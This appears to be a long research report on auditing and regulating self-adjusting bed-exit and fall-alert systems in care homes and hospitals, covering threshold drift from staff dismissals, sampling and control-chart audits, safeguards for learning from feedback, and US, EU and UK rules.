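The auditor has to set the time limit in advance. Yang and colleagues counted most deteriorations as detected if an alert came within two hours of their onset, but a bed-exit alert is useful for a minute or two at most. The auditor should also count events rather than alerts, as Handler, Feied and Gillam (2022) explain in *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden*. Suppose one resident sets off five alerts by getting up once, and another gets up without setting one off.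 The system has caught one of two events, but counting each alert as a success would give it five out of six.

The biggest weakness is incomplete records. Toyabe cites two other studies in which incident reports missed 20% and 24.5% of falls, close to the 25% missed in his own hospital. *Characteristics and consequences of falls, and preventive interventions in hospitalised patients* cites research in which a structured review of patient records found over ten times as many harmful events of all kinds as incident reports did.

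The recorded falls are also a biased sample. Staff are more likely to discover and record a fall that triggered an alert, because the alert brings them to the room. This makes the system look more sensitive than it is. But when an alert prevents a fall, that success is missing from the records, which makes the system look less sensitive than it is. These two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

### Estimating what both sources missed

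Capture-recapture is a way to estimate a total from two incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The basic formula is:

total = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both lists

In the camera study, the software caught 39 falls and staff reported 21. If 11 falls were on both lists, the formula would give 39 × 21 ÷ 11, or about 74, which is the number the reviewers found. But if alerts had led staff to the falls, the overlap might have been 18, and the formula would have given about 46, which is 28 too few.

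The method works only if an event's being on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. Staff reports and alerts usually do not meet this condition, and an auditor who ignores this will tend to underestimate the number of misses.

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) solve the problem in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* by making the second list a random sample drawn independently of the first. They estimated breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta by combining routine reports with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients' records. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) adds that researchers can limit the sample to people the first source did not test.

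The review of suppressed events works the same way. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives a formula that divides the number of newly found cases by the chance of selection, then adds the number of known cases. For the simple sample, that is 60 + 2 ÷ 0.05 = 100 real events, the same total as before.

An auditor can also review continuous video from randomly chosen hours to find movements that the sensor never scored. This is slower and records people in their bedrooms for long periods, so it needs their consent.

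### Control charts

The checks so far each describe one period. A control chart combines repeated results to show when a change is larger than chance would explain. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is useful for gradual drift because it adds up small shortfalls. To detect a drop in sensitivity, an auditor calculates:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + μ − mᵢ − k)

Here mᵢ is the sensitivity measured in month i, μ is the expected sensitivity and k is an allowance for unimportant variation. The chart signals when S exceeds a limit, h. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula and sets h at four times the measure's standard deviation.

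In the invented ward, sensitivity starts at 84% and declines as the threshold rises by 0.05 a month. In this example, the monthly measurements have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, k is 2 and h is 20. Without random variation, the sum is 0.5 in the second month and 5.8 in the fourth. The chart signals in the seventh month, when the sum is 24.8 and sensitivity is 74%. A rule that signaled only when a single month fell 15 points below normal would not signal until the eleventh month, when sensitivity is 67%.

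This example is optimistic because measuring sensitivity that precisely takes about 53 known real attempts a month, and the ward has only 20. It would have to pool data over several months or with other wards. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) warn in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* that CUSUM results depend strongly on the number of cases and the normal failure rate, so the same limits will not suit both a large hospital and a small home.

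A higher limit produces fewer false signals but misses more real changes. In simulations of clinical risk models, *KAISEN* (2026) tested several limits with 48 runs each. At four standard deviations, the chart detected 41 of the 48 changes and gave a false signal about once every 10 periods. At eight, it detected 38 and gave a false signal about once every 52 periods. A home that charts each of 30 residents separately every month would therefore get about three false signals a month at four standard deviations and roughly one every two months at eight. If staff ignored audit signals because most were false, the audit would have the same alarm fatigue problem as the alerts.

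In the Bern log, a chart comparing the circulation model's performance for men and women briefly crossed its warning limit and then fell back. Noori and colleagues think the likely cause was the small number of patients in each 18-day period.

Charts by resident, shift and unit are still necessary because an average can hide a large loss of sensitivity for one person. For a single resident, it makes more sense to chart the threshold itself, which the log records exactly. Any rise without an approved reason is a finding, even without statistical analysis. Sensitivity can be estimated from sampled events for whole shifts or units, where there are enough cases.

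Even a plain chart of alert counts can be useful. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of counts for 226 alert rules at an Oregon hospital. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which users or analysts had noticed. One alert about a blood thinner had dropped from at least 60 a month to fewer than 10 after a routine update to the medication list. About a third of the rules were too irregular for control charts. Among the rest, the charts flagged 62 rules, including 18 of the 19 that an expert had judged unusual, but the expert considered the other 44 normal.

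A chart like this would flag the invented ward's falling alert count by about the fourth month. The ward's manager might well take the drop as good news, so someone would still have to check the suppressed events.

### Settings, sensors, residents or staffing?

Sensitivity can fall for reasons other than threshold drift. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* describes an alert about thyroid tests for patients on a heart drug that stopped working because another system had changed the drug's internal code. Retraining the model or restoring its threshold would not have helped. Comparing several checks can usually narrow down the cause.

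| What changed | Reference set | Original version on live data | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or model | Current version catches fewer events | Sends alerts that the current version does not | A change in the settings or version log |
| Sensor or data feed | Same results as before | Also gets worse | Staged events may fail |
| Residents' behaviour | Same results as before | Also changes | Staged events still work |
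| Staffing | Same results as before | Little or no change | Slower responses and more dismissals |

Several causes can occur together, and one can lead to another. In a system that learns from dismissals, a staffing shortage may slow responses at first and raise the threshold months later. Staff can also affect scores even when the system isn't learning from them. The Bern model's scores tended to be lower when laboratory tests were older, so a unit that ordered fewer tests might get fewer warnings from the same software.

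A control chart can also signal because the residents have changed, even if the system is working as before. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* describes this problem in surgery, where a CUSUM chart may signal because a hospital has begun treating different patients. Surgical charts adjust for this by comparing each patient's result with the result predicted from their risk. A care home could adjust more simply by comparing residents of similar mobility, or the same residents over time.

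### An audit schedule and criteria for restoring an earlier version

Some evidence supports each method, but very little supports a particular timetable. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire clinical models in practice. The intervals below are therefore a matter of judgement.

| When | Check | Support for the method |
|---|---|---|
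| Every day | Automatic report of offline sensors and changed settings | Mostly judgement; missing data and unnoticed changes have disabled other hospital alerts |
| Every month | Threshold chart for each resident; alert counts by unit; one staged event per sensor | Field evidence for alert counts; judgement for the rest |
| Every three months | Weighted sample of suppressed events; match alerts to known falls | Strong statistical theory for sampling; good evidence that fall records are incomplete |
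| Before and after every update, and every three months for a self-adjusting system | Replay of the reference set | Researchers use it to compare systems; no trial shows that it prevents harm |
| For four weeks after a major change, or when a chart signals | Original version running silently | Field evidence that live testing finds problems; judgement for the length |
| Every year | Add new recordings to the reference set, keeping the old ones for comparison | Judgement |

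A small home could not do all of this alone. The maker could run the replays and supply the sampling software, but someone independent of the maker should choose the sample and check the labels. To compare the results, they could use a standard from computer security. Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how much a filter reduces alerts at a fixed rate of missed threats, and reporting whether the filter's performance declines over time. By this standard, a quieter version would count as an improvement only if it did not miss more real events.

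Before seeing the results, the home should also decide what would make it restore an earlier version, much as the Melbourne hospitals set a limit on extra falls before their trial of fewer bed alarms. For an invented home that requires a sensitivity of at least 70%, the rules might be:

- **Restore at once** if even the upper end of the estimated range for sensitivity is below 70%.
- **Restore at once** if the current version misses at least five more events in a reference set of 100 than the last approved version.
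- **Return to the last approved setting** if a threshold has risen without a recorded reason and approval.
- **Stop automatic changes and review more events** if the best estimate is below 70% but the range extends above it.
- **Restore while investigating** if someone has a serious fall without an alert and a replay shows that the approved version would have sent one.

In the worked example, the best estimate is 60% and the narrower range is 31% to 77%. The home would stop automatic changes and review more events. This is a cautious response to weak evidence, but a home with very frail residents might reasonably restore the earlier version straight away. The figures of 70% and five events are judgements about acceptable risk and cannot be derived from statistics.

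Restoring an old version would take the invented ward from about 9 alerts a month back to 175, and staff might begin ignoring them again. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* reports that three emergency department alerts, run silently for four weeks before launch, fired 844 times in about 9,000 visits. A ward that has kept all its scores can immediately count how many alerts the old threshold would have produced, without leaving residents less protected for another month. It could then add staff at the busiest times or restore the old threshold first for the residents most likely to fall. Automatic adjustment would have to stay off in the meantime, or the same dismissals would start to raise the threshold again.

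## How can a system learn from staff responses without suppressing true alerts?

Restoring a low threshold brings back the false alerts, so ward staff will keep wanting systems that learn which alerts to drop. Such a system needs better labels than dismissals and firm limits on how far it can change by itself. Most of the safeguards take staff time, reduce residents' privacy or produce extra alerts, and much of the evidence for them comes from outside bed-exit monitoring.

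### Asking for a reason in one tap

A dismissal can mean many things, so the simplest remedy is to ask staff why they dismissed the alert. When a nurse closes an alert, the phone could show four buttons for choosing a reason.

| Answer | What the system may learn |
|---|---|
| "False" | Nobody was leaving bed, provided the log shows that someone entered the room |
| "Real but no help needed" | The sensor was right, and a clinician may decide that this person does not need the alert |
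| "Already there" | The sensor was right, and alerts could pause while staff are in the room |
| "Could not attend" | Nothing about the person, but something about staffing |
| No answer | Nothing |

Reason menus have a poor record in prescribing software. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Physicians chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu for 37.7% of them, and "physician approved override", which only restates that they overrode the alert, for another 43.3%. They also typed 13,461 explanations, of which 68% were meaningless, such as "CCCC". Four buttons that each describe an event should work better than a long menu with options that give no reason, but a tired nurse can still press whichever is nearest.

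The system has to record an unanswered alert as having no response, not as a false alarm. Nurses in *Using a Medical Intranet of Things System to Prevent Bed Falls* said they had not responded to some bed-exit alerts because they were with another patient or were not carrying their phones, and neither reason shows whether the patient was getting up.

Treating unanswered alerts as unknown instead of false removes the apparent difference between shifts, but the system still overestimates how many alerts are true. In the invented care home, counting unanswered alerts as false made night alerts look less likely to be true than day alerts. A system that used only the answered alerts would find 9 true out of 18 by day and 4 out of 8 at night. Both estimates are 50%, well above the real share of 10%, because staff pick out the alerts that matter. This error makes the system alert too readily, which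 is safer but doesn't reduce the noise. To correct it, somebody has to check a random sample of the unanswered alerts.

### Labels from people who do not answer the alerts

The person who judges whether an alert was true should not be the nurse whose workload depends on the answer. SafelyYou, an American company that detects falls with bedroom cameras, shows how someone else can do it. A 2018 grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a remote reviewer who watches over several facilities, confirms each fall the software detects and then phones the staff. The reviewer may be busy too, but does not have to walk to the room if the fall is real. Voxel51's *How SafelyYou detected 350,000 elderly safety events with visual AI using FiftyOne* (2025) says that SafelyYou's engineers use a tool sold by Voxel51 to find wrong labels and model errors, then improve the software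 with the corrected data.

Video can show whether a dismissed alert was correct. In *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection*, Bayen, Nickels and colleagues studied falls in six Californian dementia care facilities. Of 272 falls with full video, 34% were slow, intentional descents with a safe landing. Staff were already in the room for 17% of the falls for which the team could time the response. A nurse might reasonably dismiss an alert in either situation, even though the alert would be correct.

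SafelyYou's method still has a gap for falls that score below the threshold. According to SafelyYou's *FactSheet 2021* (2021), the system deletes non-fall video within minutes and saves only falls. That protects privacy, but if the software misses a fall, the recording will probably be gone before anyone can label it. Voxel51 mentions that engineers also review missed detections but doesn't explain how they find them. According to another abstract on Grantome, the system detected 93% of 89 falls in one pilot, so it missed about six.

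The loss of privacy is considerable. Only 66 of the 193 residents in Bayen and colleagues' study took part, and some of those who stayed out, or their representatives, cited privacy. Relatives or other legal representatives gave consent because the residents had severe dementia, although a resident could refuse with a word or gesture. The cameras recorded no sound, and the bathrooms had no cameras. A system trained on the third of residents who accept cameras may also work less well for the others.

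Residents got help sooner in return, with the average wait after a fall dropping from 35.3 minutes to 7.0 once SafelyYou began phoning staff immediately. But the median had already dropped from 7.6 minutes to 2.4 in the preceding months, when staff only reviewed videos weekly, and most of the researchers had financial ties to the company. *Real-Time Video Detection of Falls in Dementia Care Facility* (Xiong, Bayen and colleagues, 2019) reports 80% fewer emergency department visits with video. There were 7 visits after 83 falls with video and 36 after 147 falls without it, so the reduction per fall was about 66%. In that pilot, the facilities' own staff reviewed the videos, which helped them decide whom to send to hospital but did not provide independent labels.

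Less revealing recordings may be enough for checking bed exits. In the Basel trial, a thermal camera recorded six-minute clips of unidentifiable silhouettes after each warning. Research assistants labelled possible falls in the clips, which nurses could not see. Eichenbrenner and colleagues contrast this approach with another Swiss hospital's camera-based bed-exit system, which data protection authorities objected to. The thermal clips have the same weakness as SafelyYou, because they began only when a system raised a warning.

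Treatment records can be used to label alarms without cameras. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* proposes rules that label an intensive care alarm as actionable if the record shows a relevant change in drugs or breathing support soon afterwards. The team left out interventions that staff record poorly or late, such as repositioning a patient. Staff probably record help with going to the toilet poorly or late too, so this method suits vital sign alarms better than bed exit alarms.

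### Limits on automatic change

Even with good labels, a system can become too quiet if its target rewards fewer alerts. The maker can prevent this by setting a minimum sensitivity. Before a change takes effect, the maker replays the reference set and blocks the change if the system would detect too few of the recorded events. In the invented ward, where sensitivity starts at 84%, a minimum of 80% would let the threshold rise only from 1.00 to 1.15. False alerts would drop from 159 a month to 125, whereas the dismissal rule took them as low as 4.

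Staff therefore still receive most of the unnecessary alerts. The reference set also needs enough events from restless residents to test detection for each of them separately, because a single minimum detection rate for the whole ward could hide a large drop for one resident.

A second limit makes the system slower to become quiet than to become alert. Suppose the threshold rises by 0.05 each month that dismissals are high, but drops by 0.25 whenever staff discover an attempt the system missed. These changes balance when staff discover one miss every five months. If they discover 5% of misses, the threshold settles where the system misses 4 of the ward's 20 monthly attempts. If they discover only 2%, it settles where the system misses 10. The rule is sensible and easy to apply, but it depends on staff discovering misses, so it cannot replace the floor.

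Human approval of each change, which Philips' Alarm Advisor already requires, can catch faults that changing a threshold cannot fix. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to help nurses identify patients with suicidal thoughts. Reviewers found that it responded to diagnoses such as depression on the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis at admission. A reviewer could correct that trigger, whereas software that learned from dismissals might only have made the alert quieter.

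Approving changes takes time and can become a habit. A manager who receives 30 proposed changes at the end of a shift may accept them all. Each request should therefore show which recorded events the new setting would have missed, as well as how many alerts it would prevent. Someone who does not answer the ward's alerts should make the decision, for the same reason that such a person should label the alerts.

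### Settings that expire

Staff sometimes mean to silence an alarm for only a few minutes. *Bed exit alert silence with automatic re-enable* (Google Patents) describes a problem with many earlier hospital beds, on which pressing Silence also turned off the bed-exit alarm. A caregiver would silence the alarm, help the patient to the bathroom and back, and forget to turn it on again, so no alarm sounded the next time the patient got up.

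In the patented design, the alarm turns itself back on when the bed senses the patient's weight. It can start in its least sensitive mode while the patient is still climbing in, then return to the original setting. While the alarm is suspended, a light blinks on the bed, and a screen at the nurses' station can show the suspension.

A nurse can also suspend the alarm before helping someone up. If the patient does not leave the bed within, for example, 30 seconds, the alarm reactivates. This prevents many "already there" alerts, so staff don't have to dismiss them and a learning system can't misread the dismissals. The nurse presses a button before helping the patient instead of afterwards. The main weakness is that the alarm stays suspended until the patient returns to bed, and the bed cannot detect what happens to them in the meantime.

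A timer is a cruder way to end a pause. Handler and colleagues analyse "snoozing", in which each alert automatically suppresses further alerts for a set period. Their worked example has a prediction every 10 minutes, two real events and a 40-minute snooze. The snooze reduces the total number of alerts from eight to three, and the false or redundant ones from six to one, while both events still get an alert.

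But the alert for the second event comes 10 minutes late, and they still give it full credit in their scoring. That delay may be acceptable for high blood pressure, but it makes an alert useless when someone is leaving bed. In their test on real blood pressure data, a 24-hour snooze cut unwanted alerts from 23 to 11 while the system still caught half of the events.

Handler and colleagues also suggest ending a snooze early if the system makes a more certain prediction. A bed sensor could use this idea to stay quiet after a patient stirs but sound if the patient then sits on the edge of the bed. Handler and colleagues test combinations of threshold and snooze length, then choose the one that produces the fewest unwanted alerts at a required sensitivity. Unlike a learned threshold, a snooze makes no lasting change to the system.

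### Showing some low-scoring events

None of these limits solves the selective labels problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes a version of it in a packing plant, where a worker learns to recognise bad apples by sight but can only check a guess by tasting the apple, which then cannot be sold. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) gives a formal version in which the learner records a star instead of a label for every case it does not flag. A care system could do the same for movements that raise no alert.

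Insurers face this problem when they investigate only the claims most likely to be fraudulent. In simulations from *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025), that strategy could keep the model from ever learning the correct pattern. Choosing claims at random, with higher-scoring claims more likely to be chosen, gave every claim some chance of investigation and appeared to solve the problem.

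Grant and Leslie study a method that automatically adjusts how often it checks cases. Before each decision, the software randomly picks one of the models that still fit the evidence and uses it to decide whether to flag the case. It therefore flags unfamiliar cases fairly often at first and less often as it learns. Grant and Leslie prove that the total loss from learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the average loss per case keeps shrinking. But the proof assumes that flagging a case always reveals the truth, which isn't so when nobody answers the alert.

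On a ward, this checking produces extra false alerts. The table shows what would happen in the invented ward after its threshold has drifted to 2.65. "Just below" means within one point of the threshold.

| Rule | Alerts per month | True alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 9 | 5.2 | 56% |
| Also send 5% of suppressed movements | 60 | 5.9 | 10% |
| Also send half of those just below the threshold and 2% of the rest | 55 | 9.1 | 17% |
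| No sampling, threshold lowered to 1.72 | 55 | 12.2 | 22% |

A plain 5% sample makes the alerts about as unreliable as they were before the drift began, and finds less than one extra true event a month. Concentrating the sample on movements just below the threshold finds about four extra events. But lowering the threshold would reach more people with the same number of alerts, so sampling is worthwhile only for what the system can learn from it about the lowest scores. Sending the sample to a remote reviewer makes more sense, because the reviewer can check a clip without disturbing anyone. The reviewer would still need to phone the ward if a clip showed someone in danger.

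As in an audit, the system has to give more weight to sampled events that were less likely to be selected. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses this correction because checks aimed at priority cases bias the feedback even before conditions change. One of its methods also saves some labels for regular checks, collects a few more after a surprising result, and tests a switch to another model before keeping it.

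### Learning from labels that may be wrong

Software can correct for wrong labels if it knows how often they occur. Suppose staff answer a share *s* of true alerts and a smaller share *f* of false ones. If they answer a share *a* of all alerts, the share that is really true is:

share true = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the invented care home, day staff answer 90% of true alerts, 10% of false alerts and 18% of all alerts. From these rates, the formula correctly gives the share of alerts that are true as 0.08 ÷ 0.80, or 10%. It also gives 10% for night staff, who answer 40% of true alerts, 4.4% of false alerts and 8% of all alerts.

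The usual shortcut is to assume the error rates are the same for everyone. Across both shifts, staff answer 65% of true alerts and 7.2% of false ones. With those averages, the formula estimates that 19% of day alerts and 1% of night alerts are true. Without any correction, the estimates were 18% and 8%, so the correction made the night estimate much worse. Workload affects the labels, and with averaged error rates, its effect appears in the estimates as a difference between residents.

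Using separate error rates for each shift would fix this example, but those rates are hard to measure. Checking 100 night alerts would uncover about 10 true ones. If staff had answered 4 of those, their real response rate to true alerts could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Error rates also differ between busy and quiet nights, and separating those would leave even fewer true alerts in each group.

A more cautious approach is to give each unlabelled case a lower and an upper limit for the chance that its label is positive, then train the model against a worst-case estimate based on those limits. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) propose this method in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. They also prove that retraining only on cases above a threshold can move a model as far from the right one as its settings allow, even if the population never changes, so leaving out the unlabelled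 cases is not safe.

For a common type of model, the limit on the error from one round of retraining is proportional to the share of unlabelled cases multiplied by the average width of their ranges. If half of the cases have no label and the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, the product is 0.5. If a random check narrows the range to between 5% and 25%, the product falls to 0.1, and the limit on the error is one-fifth as large. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. However, it assumes that the labels it has are correct, so it can handle a nurse who gives no answer but not one who presses "false" without looking.

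### Would the safeguards add to the burden?

Nurses might fairly object that they dismiss alerts because they have too much to do, and that these proposals add to their work with more buttons, reviews and approvals. One of the Melbourne nurses interviewed by Considine and colleagues said the ward had more people on alarms than nurses who could manage them.

Using the buttons would take little time. At the Basel radar system's rate of about ten alerts per patient per day, a three-second tap after each one adds 30 seconds, compared with about 28 minutes that nurses spent in the room after warnings. But three seconds can matter to a nurse who is holding up another patient, and interruptions disrupt work for longer than they last. To limit them, the phone could show the buttons for only one alert in ten, chosen at random, and the room's sensors could fill in "already there". People away from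 the ward should handle reviews and approvals, which costs money but spares nurses the distraction.

A ward can often reduce its alerts without changing the threshold. In Basel, rooms with radar had fewer warnings than rooms with contact mats, and nurses spent a median of 16 minutes per patient per day responding, compared with 23 in the rooms with mats. *Enhancing Patient Safety Through an Integrated Internet of Things Patient Care System* describes a mattress that sends separate notices when a patient is sitting on the bed, sitting on its edge or leaving it. Staff choose which of the early notices they want for each patient. This is safer than the two-second delay some sensors use to avoid false alarms, because that delay also makes help arrive later.

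Better alert routing would also help. The pagers on the Melbourne ward worked only within about 50 metres, and nurses had to walk to the bedside to stop the noise. Nurses said that inexperienced colleagues put alarms on every confused patient, and that the ward relied on alarms at night because only three staff were on duty. Removing unnecessary alarms and adding a fourth person at night would address these problems directly. New sensors and extra staff are expensive, but training a system on the dismissals of an understaffed ward would only hide the shortage. A ward that cannot spare anyone to check the training labels should keep automatic learning switched off.

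## What do regulators require of alert systems that change after installation?

Whether a ward breaks a rule by keeping automatic learning switched on depends on how the law classifies its alarm. Most duties to test a change, record it or report a failure come from medical device law. The same pressure pad can be a medical device in the United States but an ordinary aid to daily living in Great Britain.

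### Which alert systems are medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places fall alarms in class I, its lowest-risk group of medical devices. According to FDA's *Product Classification*, their makers must register and follow manufacturing-quality rules but do not need FDA clearance before selling them.

That exemption may not cover newer systems. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 21.880.2400 Bed-patient monitor*, describes a battery-powered device under a mattress that signals when a patient tries to leave the bed. A maker loses the exemption if its product uses fundamentally different technology, which might well include a ceiling radar with a neural network. Sensors for vital signs are in a higher class. The FDA cleared Hillrom's contactless heart and breathing monitor for hospital beds as a class II device in 2021, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that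 republishes the agency's records.

In Great Britain, by contrast, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA)'s *Assistive technology* lists "personal alarm systems (including fall alarms)" among products that are not medical devices. The MHRA's *Borderlines with medical devices and other products in Great Britain*, updated in June 2026, adds that telecare alarm systems are unlikely to be medical devices. Both documents are guidance, and whether a particular product is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker states in the labelling, instructions and advertising.

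The wording of the British definition helps to explain this. It covers products for preventing disease, but for injuries it lists only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. A product sold to prevent falls therefore fits the definition poorly, even though its failure could leave someone with a broken hip. Northern Ireland applies the European Union's device rules instead.

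EU authorities decide case by case whether borderline products count as medical devices, with help from the Medical Device Coordination Group's non-binding *Manual on borderline and classification for medical devices* (2026). If software is a device and monitors a physiological process, it is in class IIa, or IIb if a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*. Leaving a bed is not obviously a physiological process, so a plain bed-exit alarm could be in class I or not be a device. A fall-risk prediction that guides treatment is more likely to be in class IIa.

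The NHS warns makers in *Determining if a technology is a medical device* that later changes to a product's use or functions could turn it into a medical device. Adding breathing-rate measurement to a bed-exit alarm might do so, but a rising alert threshold probably would not, because the product's stated purpose stays the same.

### Could an American change control plan cover learning from dismissals?

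A maker whose AI device needs FDA review can ask the agency to authorise future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission each time.

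The FDA reviews these plans only as part of a marketing submission. The maker of a class I bed alarm that is exempt from submissions therefore has no submission in which to include a plan, and can change the alarm with less outside review than a heart monitor would get. American design rules still apply to class I devices that run on software, so the maker has to test and document design changes, but the FDA may see those records only if it inspects the company.

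If a radar system does need clearance, its plan can include automatic changes and changes that differ from one site to another, so learning at a single care home is not ruled out in principle. The difficulty is describing that learning precisely enough. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for devices in general, explains that a plan should contain only a few specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. "The system adapts to staff feedback" would hardly meet that standard. A plan to move the invented ward's threshold between 1.00 and 1.15, if sensitivity on a reference set stays above 80%, has a much better chance of meeting it.

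Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) reports that, under the same draft, a plan could include changes that significantly modify an existing risk, but not changes that may introduce a new one. Every bed alarm already misses some exits, so a maker could argue that a higher threshold only modifies an existing risk. Testing would be the harder obstacle, because it would need independently checked events, probably including some from the home where the alarm is used.

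A plan would also make changes more visible to the home. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the labelling should disclose that the device has a plan, what changes the maker has made and how users will hear about them.

### American duties once an alarm is in use

Once a device is on sale, American law depends heavily on reports of harm. Makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and about malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report such deaths to the FDA and the maker, and such injuries to the maker, but they do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

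This reporting system is poorly suited to catching threshold drift. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications or perform as intended, so a threshold that rises as its designer specified may not count as a malfunction. An injury would still be reportable, but only if someone suspected that the alarm had played a part. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but the request imposed no new duty.

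Care providers have separate obligations. From 2014, the Joint Commission required the hospitals it accredits to manage alarms as a safety priority, including by deciding who could change alarm limits or switch alarms off. It replaced that set of safety goals in January 2026, so a hospital would need to check which alarm duties its current standards include. Federal rules require nursing homes to provide adequate supervision and assistive devices to prevent accidents, and to keep equipment in safe working order. Inspectors also check whether an alarm acts as a restraint. A home could pass inspection on all of these points without measuring how many exits its alarm misses.

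### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem directly. It applies to high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they are sold or installed. Their makers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

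The invented ward has a loop of this kind, because each suppressed alert removes a staff response from the next month's data. Article 15(4) applies less clearly to the first step, in which a tired nurse dismisses a true alert, because that error comes from a person rather than a biased output. The Act's separate requirements on data quality and risk management would have to cover such errors.

However, few bed alarms are likely to be covered. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates that an AI component in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. A class I device normally needs no such assessment. Article 15(4) would therefore not apply to most bed-exit alarms that are in class I or are not medical devices, even though their whole purpose is safety.

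For systems that are covered, the duties are fairly extensive:

- The maker must design the system to log relevant events automatically.
- The maker must monitor the system's performance after sale.
- The care provider must monitor the system in use, following the maker's instructions.
- A provider with reason to think that the system poses a risk must tell the maker and the authorities, and stop using it.

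The last of these duties is unusual because it can arise before anyone is hurt. The European Commission's *Recital 155* links monitoring after sale to the risks of systems that keep learning. But makers and providers need only keep the logs they control for six months, unless another law requires longer. Six months is too short to capture drift as slow as the invented ward's.

The Act also has a rough equivalent of the American change control plan. If a maker describes future changes at the first conformity assessment, making them later does not count as a substantial modification that would require a new assessment.

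Lawmakers have postponed nearly all of this. The 2026 regulation moved the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The date for the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III of the Act is earlier, 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

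A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A maker could argue that a self-adjusting threshold is part of the original design. If so, the exemption would continue no matter how far the threshold moved over the years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which could affect homes run by local government.

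Medical devices might also become exempt from most of the Act, including Article 15(4). LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them from Section A to Section B of the list of regulated products. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B. The July 2026 regulation left medical devices in Section A.

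The new Article 4a already helps anyone who wants to audit a system voluntarily. It allows makers and users of AI to process sensitive personal data, such as health records, where this is strictly necessary to detect harmful bias. It gives particular weight to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. The safeguards are strict, and the article does not require anyone to check for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

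### Britain's guidance on monitored wards

Since June 2025, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their products after sale and to report serious incidents to the MHRA. These duties do not apply to a fall alarm sold as an aid to daily living, though other product safety law may still require it to be safe for its intended purpose.

Camera systems on psychiatric wards have separate guidance, NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*. NHS England published it in February 2025, after complaints about surveillance and a review that found no good evidence that the technology improved safety. Providers must define a product's purpose when they buy it, adopt a policy for it, train their staff, including agency workers, and regularly measure its effect on patients. If the evidence for a product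 is limited, they should arrange a trial and an independent evaluation before a full rollout.

Two of the rules are relevant to systems that learn. Providers should not use patients' personal data for anything except those patients' own care without consent or another lawful basis, so a supplier would need such a basis to retrain its software on ward recordings. NHS England also rejects technology as a solution to low staffing, and a system that learns from the alerts an overstretched night shift dismisses comes close to being such a solution.

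A provider must repeat its assessments before using a product on a different type of ward. NHS England's eight principles have no equivalent rule for software that changes while in use on the same ward. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, called the principles vague and objected that they leave individual trusts to make sure the technology is lawful and ethical.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care services in England, can examine how a ward uses these systems. Under its *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, inspectors look at whether staff understand the uses that both the maker and the provider intended, and whether patients still get enough care in person. The MHRA, not the CQC, regulates the devices themselves, so neither body necessarily examines how the threshold has changed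 on an alarm that is not classed as a medical device.

### What the alarm standard adds

IEC 60601-1-8, the international alarm standard, applies to medical electrical equipment, so it is of little help with alarms sold as ordinary care technology unless a buyer writes it into the contract.

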